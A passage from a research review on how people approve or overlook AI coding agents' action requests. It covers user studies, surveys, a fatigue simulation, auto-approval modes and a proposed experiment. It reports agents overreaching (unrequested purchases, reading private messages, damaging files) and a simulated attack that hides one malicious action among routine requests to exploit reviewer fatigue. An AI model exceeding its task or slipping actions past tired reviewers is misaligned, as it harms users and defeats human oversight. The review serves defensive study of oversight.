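In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found much better judgement in a different setting. The study's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

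One group of 34 participants had to approve or deny every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the unnecessary ones. People who approved without reading would have approved both at the same rate, so these participants were distinguishing between them. They spent only about eight seconds on each action.

Fewer prompts didn't produce better decisions. A second group of 44 participants saw only the ten requests a model had selected, and approved 46% of the overreaching ones. A third group of 35 wrote rules in advance to allow an action, block it or ask first. They mostly chose to be asked, and approved 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them. The comparison with the third group is weaker because its participants saw only the actions their own rules required them to review, and Yan added some of these participants after random assignment had ended.

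Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The group's approval rate for the other six actions was 32%.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, while the testers in Anthropic's study had to interpret a command. That may explain much of the difference in results, although the participants, session lengths and severity of the actions also differed.

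People also miss problems when they have time to look. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and they had made generic checks or misread evidence of it. The experiment covered finished work rather than approval prompts, but it suggests that a slower, more attentive reviewer would still approve some bad requests.

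### What developers say they do

Survey answers suggest that people take more care than Anthropic's experiment did. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access.

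If that account of behaviour were accurate, we would expect far more than 13.6% of testers to refuse a clearly dangerous command. People probably behave differently in a paid test and also overestimate their own care.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily take the same care when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others it was 67%, a difference too small to be reliable in a sample of this size. Developers were least likely to approve reading passwords or other sensitive files this way, but 21% still often did.

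Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but the association held after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey doesn't show whether the requests they approved without close review were harmful.

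### Habit, trust and overload

Over several months, reviewers also become more lenient towards AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten proposed changes from AI agents on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

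Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because people commented less as they approved more. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. They didn't measure the code's quality and concede that they can't rule out that it improved.

If attention does run out, asking about everything could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this in a simulation with 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With *C* = 25, sending every request to the reviewer lets through 57% of the dangerous actions. Sending only the riskiest 64% lets through 42%, even though a program allows the rest without human review.

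The simulation also includes an attack much like push fatigue, in which an attacker hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the system asks about 88% of the routine actions, 50 of them are enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time.

Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and that only a study of real people could confirm it. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything also looks optimistic beside Anthropic's 17%. If people start that low, fatigue can lower their performance less, and the bigger gain would come from making requests easier to judge.

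### Turning the prompts off

Many users skip some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, because they let the agent run any Python or Node program.

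Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them have therefore moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is still a form of supervision.

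*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate the risk of automatic approval per session.

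GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* introduces a setting that lets companies block "yolo mode", in which Copilot's command-line tool and the VS Code editor skip permission prompts. GitHub made this the first governance control in its enterprise-managed settings, which suggests that customers were worried about employees using the mode, though GitHub doesn't publish how many do. Blocking it brings back prompts that people had chosen to avoid, but doesn't ensure that they read them.

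Reducing the number of prompts seems more promising. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut them by 84% in internal use, but doesn't explain how Anthropic measured this. At that rate, a session with 60 prompts would have about ten. If the decline in Anthropic's later experiment came from the number of prompts, this would move a user from the 5% end of the range towards the 17% end, which is better but still poor.

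Anthropic went further by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the planted command. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted. Anthropic conceded then that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

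### An experiment to settle it

The table shows which of these studies can separate sound requests from unread ones.

| Study | Method | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, approval rate | Product records | No, it doesn't record which requests were harmful |
| Anthropic, planted command | 1,053 testers, one dangerous prompt each | Yes, for refusals of dangerous commands |
| Yan | 113 people, 18 simulated actions | Yes, with necessary and unnecessary actions |
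| Wu and colleagues | Survey of 203 developers | No, it relies on what people report |
| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviews and a survey of 115 | No, it relies on what people report |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,429 code reviews | No, it doesn't measure the quality of the code |
| Turan | Simulation | No, it assumes how people tire |

Asking for approval every time, instead of leaving an elevation window open, helps much more if people judge prompts with care. Suppose a user's window is open a quarter of the time, and an agent attempts one harmful action at a random moment. If people refuse 13.6% of harmful requests, about 90% of such actions go through with the window and 86% with a check every time, so the extra prompts hardly help. If people refuse 60%, as in Yan's first group, the figures are 55% and 40%, and the extra prompts are probably worth having. Both calculations assume the user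 is at the computer. The extra prompts also help when the user is away, because a request that nobody answers doesn't go through.

A good experiment would give developers realistic work in an isolated copy of a project and randomly assign them an agent that asks for approval 5, 20 or 80 times an hour. Each person would see only one harmful request, at a random point, because someone who catches one will start looking for more. Researchers would also count refusals of routine requests, since a person who refuses everything catches every harmful request. Paying participants according to the state of the project at the end would give them a financial stake in the outcome.

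Some participants should answer the prompts with a click, some with a password and some with a touch on a security key. Half of each group should see a plain description of the action, and the other half only the command. Comparing the three groups would show whether the effort of authenticating makes people stop and think, which none of the studies above tested.

A study would need a little over 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 17% to 12% would take nearly 800 per group.
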